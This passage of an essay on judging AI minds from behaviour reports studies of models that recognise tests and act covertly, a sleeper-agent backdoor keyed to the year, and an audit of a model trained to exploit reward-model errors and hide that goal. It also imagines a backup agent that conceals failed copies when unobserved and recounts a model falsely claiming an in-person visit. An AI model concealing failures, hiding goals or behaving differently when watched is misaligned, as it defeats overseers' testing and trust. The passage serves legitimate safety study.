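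### Why reports of feelings are weaker evidence

Grzankowski and colleagues concede that when a model says it is in pain, training on human text plausibly competes with real pain as the explanation. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* is similarly cautious about such reports, and mentions a Claude instance that Anthropic put in charge of a small vending business in its offices. The instance claimed to have visited an address in person, and said it would deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

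We can accept this argument for "I am worried" and reject it for "The backup is complete" because an administrator can vary what the second sentence is about. If the agent had merely learned how administrators end their messages, it should often report success whatever the log contains. If it reports success after a sound copy and failure after a failed one, even when the log has an unusual format, then old text about other people's servers doesn't explain which message it sends. Outputs alone don't allow the same check on the worry, because nobody can inspect it the way they can inspect the disk.

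*Three frameworks for AI mentality* draws a related distinction between shallow and deep mental concepts. We apply shallow ones, such as belief and desire, mostly on the basis of stable patterns of behaviour. Deep ones, such as nausea, also concern the bodily or computational processes behind the behaviour. Mental imagery is also a deep concept. People who lack it can often decide correctly whether two drawings show the same object from different angles, but we say that they do this without images, not that they have images of another sort.

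Consciousness is the most disputed case. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) treat behaviour as one of five levels at which a theory might locate what matters for consciousness. In their statistical model, evidence about a system's fine-grained organisation counts for more than evidence about its surface. Their illustrative assessments of current language models ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on which theories they favoured and how they read the evidence. They stress that this spread reflects those assumptions, not a measured range of probabilities. An observer with only outputs can therefore say much less about whether an agent suffers than about what it believes.

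### Actors and characters

Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that users think of a chatbot as playing a role. Readers of a novel can predict what a character will do without assuming that the character has a mind. Users could likewise predict what the backup agent will do by thinking of it as playing a conscientious administrator.

*Three frameworks for AI mentality* objects that ordinary role play involves an actor as well as a character. When the character sounds angry, it is because the actor intends him to. If there are no real beliefs or intentions anywhere in the model, it is unclear why we can predict what its characters will do by attributing beliefs and intentions to them.

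One answer is that the beliefs were those of the people who wrote the training text. In the 1920s the Surrealists played a game called exquisite corpse, in which each player added to a story or drawing after seeing only a fragment of the others' work. The result could make sense even though nobody had planned it. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* argues that this comparison suits older models, which drifted from one voice to another, better than current assistants. Current assistants keep a stable character while they search the web, interpret new images and work with other agents. The people who wrote the training text could not have intended a reply to a server log that didn't exist when they were writing.

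This is a good reason to think that something in the system keeps track of the log. But the agent may be very different from the character it plays. To play a conscientious administrator, it has to register that a copy failed and that such a person would report it, but it doesn't have to care about the files. Similarly, an actor who plays a nurse convincingly may know a lot about medicine and still not stop to help at an accident. The real administrator needs to know whether the agent would keep playing the part if it thought nobody was watching.

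### Models that recognise tests

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published a study of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding important information. They trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about principles against these actions before acting. Its rate of covert actions across 26 tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent.

But the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation looked like a test. Over one experimental training run, the rate of such remarks rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. The researchers also found evidence that recognising a test made models less likely to act covertly, so some of the improvement may have come from better recognition rather than better conduct. The problem may be larger than the remarks suggest, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. These models are no longer current,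 but the difficulty isn't specific to them.

An invented example shows how serious it can be. Suppose the backup agent conceals 10 per cent of failed copies in real work, but none when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 90 per cent of tests. The rate of concealment that the engineer observes is then:

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10% = 1%

If she runs 10,000 tests instead of 1,000, she will get a more precise estimate of the wrong number. More tests reduce random error, but they don't remove the systematic difference between the tests and the work they are supposed to represent.

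The agent might also behave worse in a test. If it infers that the files are dummies, it may not protect them, and the engineer will think it more careless than it is.

Pretending is harder in one way for a language model than for a person, however. A person can look through a window to see whether anyone is there, but a model with fixed weights has only the text and other data it receives. If a test gives it exactly the same input as a real job, it must give every possible reply the same probability in both. The engineer can therefore replay the records of past jobs, or ask the agent to sort her tests from real work. If it tries and can't tell them apart, it probably can't adjust its conduct either, although it might fail the sorting task on purpose.

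Replaying past jobs won't reveal how a model responds to something that hasn't happened yet. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. An engineer who tested only with the earlier date would have seen nothing wrong, like the observer in Moore's theorem who stops pressing the button too soon.

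Engineers with access to a model's activations can also change them and observe how it behaves. Anthropic reported in 2025 that when it weakened activations associated with recognising tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved somewhat more in some cases. This is like removing a pretender's suspicion that someone is watching and then observing what he does.

### An audit with a known answer

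Investigators can rarely check whether they have found a model's real goal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this problem by choosing the goal themselves. They trained a model to write whatever it believed would be rated highly by reward models, the programs that score replies during training. The model learned from invented documents about dozens of supposed errors in these programs, such as rating recipes more highly if they contain chocolate. Marks's team rewarded it for exploiting some of the errors, and it then exploited others without ever having been rewarded for doing so. This suggests that it had acquired a general goal and not just a list of habits. The researchers also trained it not to disclose the goal when asked.

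Four teams who didn't know the goal then tried to find it. The three that had the weights and the training data succeeded. Their methods included interviewing the model, searching the training data, and using sparse autoencoders, which break activations into parts that are easier to interpret. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the replies, and it failed.

The audit is only limited evidence against relying on behaviour, because a single team failed and the successful teams had two advantages over it, the model's weights and its training data. The training data are the model's history, which is where Skinner told psychologists to look, so they don't count as internal evidence. The audit doesn't show how well a team would have done with the training data and outputs but no weights.

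The model's outputs could have given the fourth team the evidence it needed, but the team didn't find the prompt that would have produced it. In a follow-up, when the researchers already knew the goal, they got the model to reveal it by having it write the user's side of the conversation. The model had learned to keep the goal secret when writing as the assistant, but not when writing as the user.

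*AuditBench*, a larger repetition by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues in 2026, supports this reading. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it did not disclose when asked, and gave an automated investigator different sets of tools. Tools that examined the models' internals sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that used only outputs, especially those in which other models generated varied prompts. Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, so the result may not hold for goals that arise in other ways.

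The two studies count against testing too little behaviour and against ignoring a model's history or activations when they are available. They don't count against the demand for public evidence, since every successful method used records that a second team could check. The models in these studies also differ from Block's machine, which no typed input could expose, because each behaved differently from an ordinary model under some condition that an investigator could create.

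The teams in the 2025 audit also had the advantage of knowing there was something to find, so they could keep looking after a week's worth of ideas had failed. An engineer who tries thousands of varied prompts on the backup agent and finds no hidden goal has some evidence that there isn't one. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the same search finds goals that other people have planted, and on whether a goal that nobody planted would be as easy to find.
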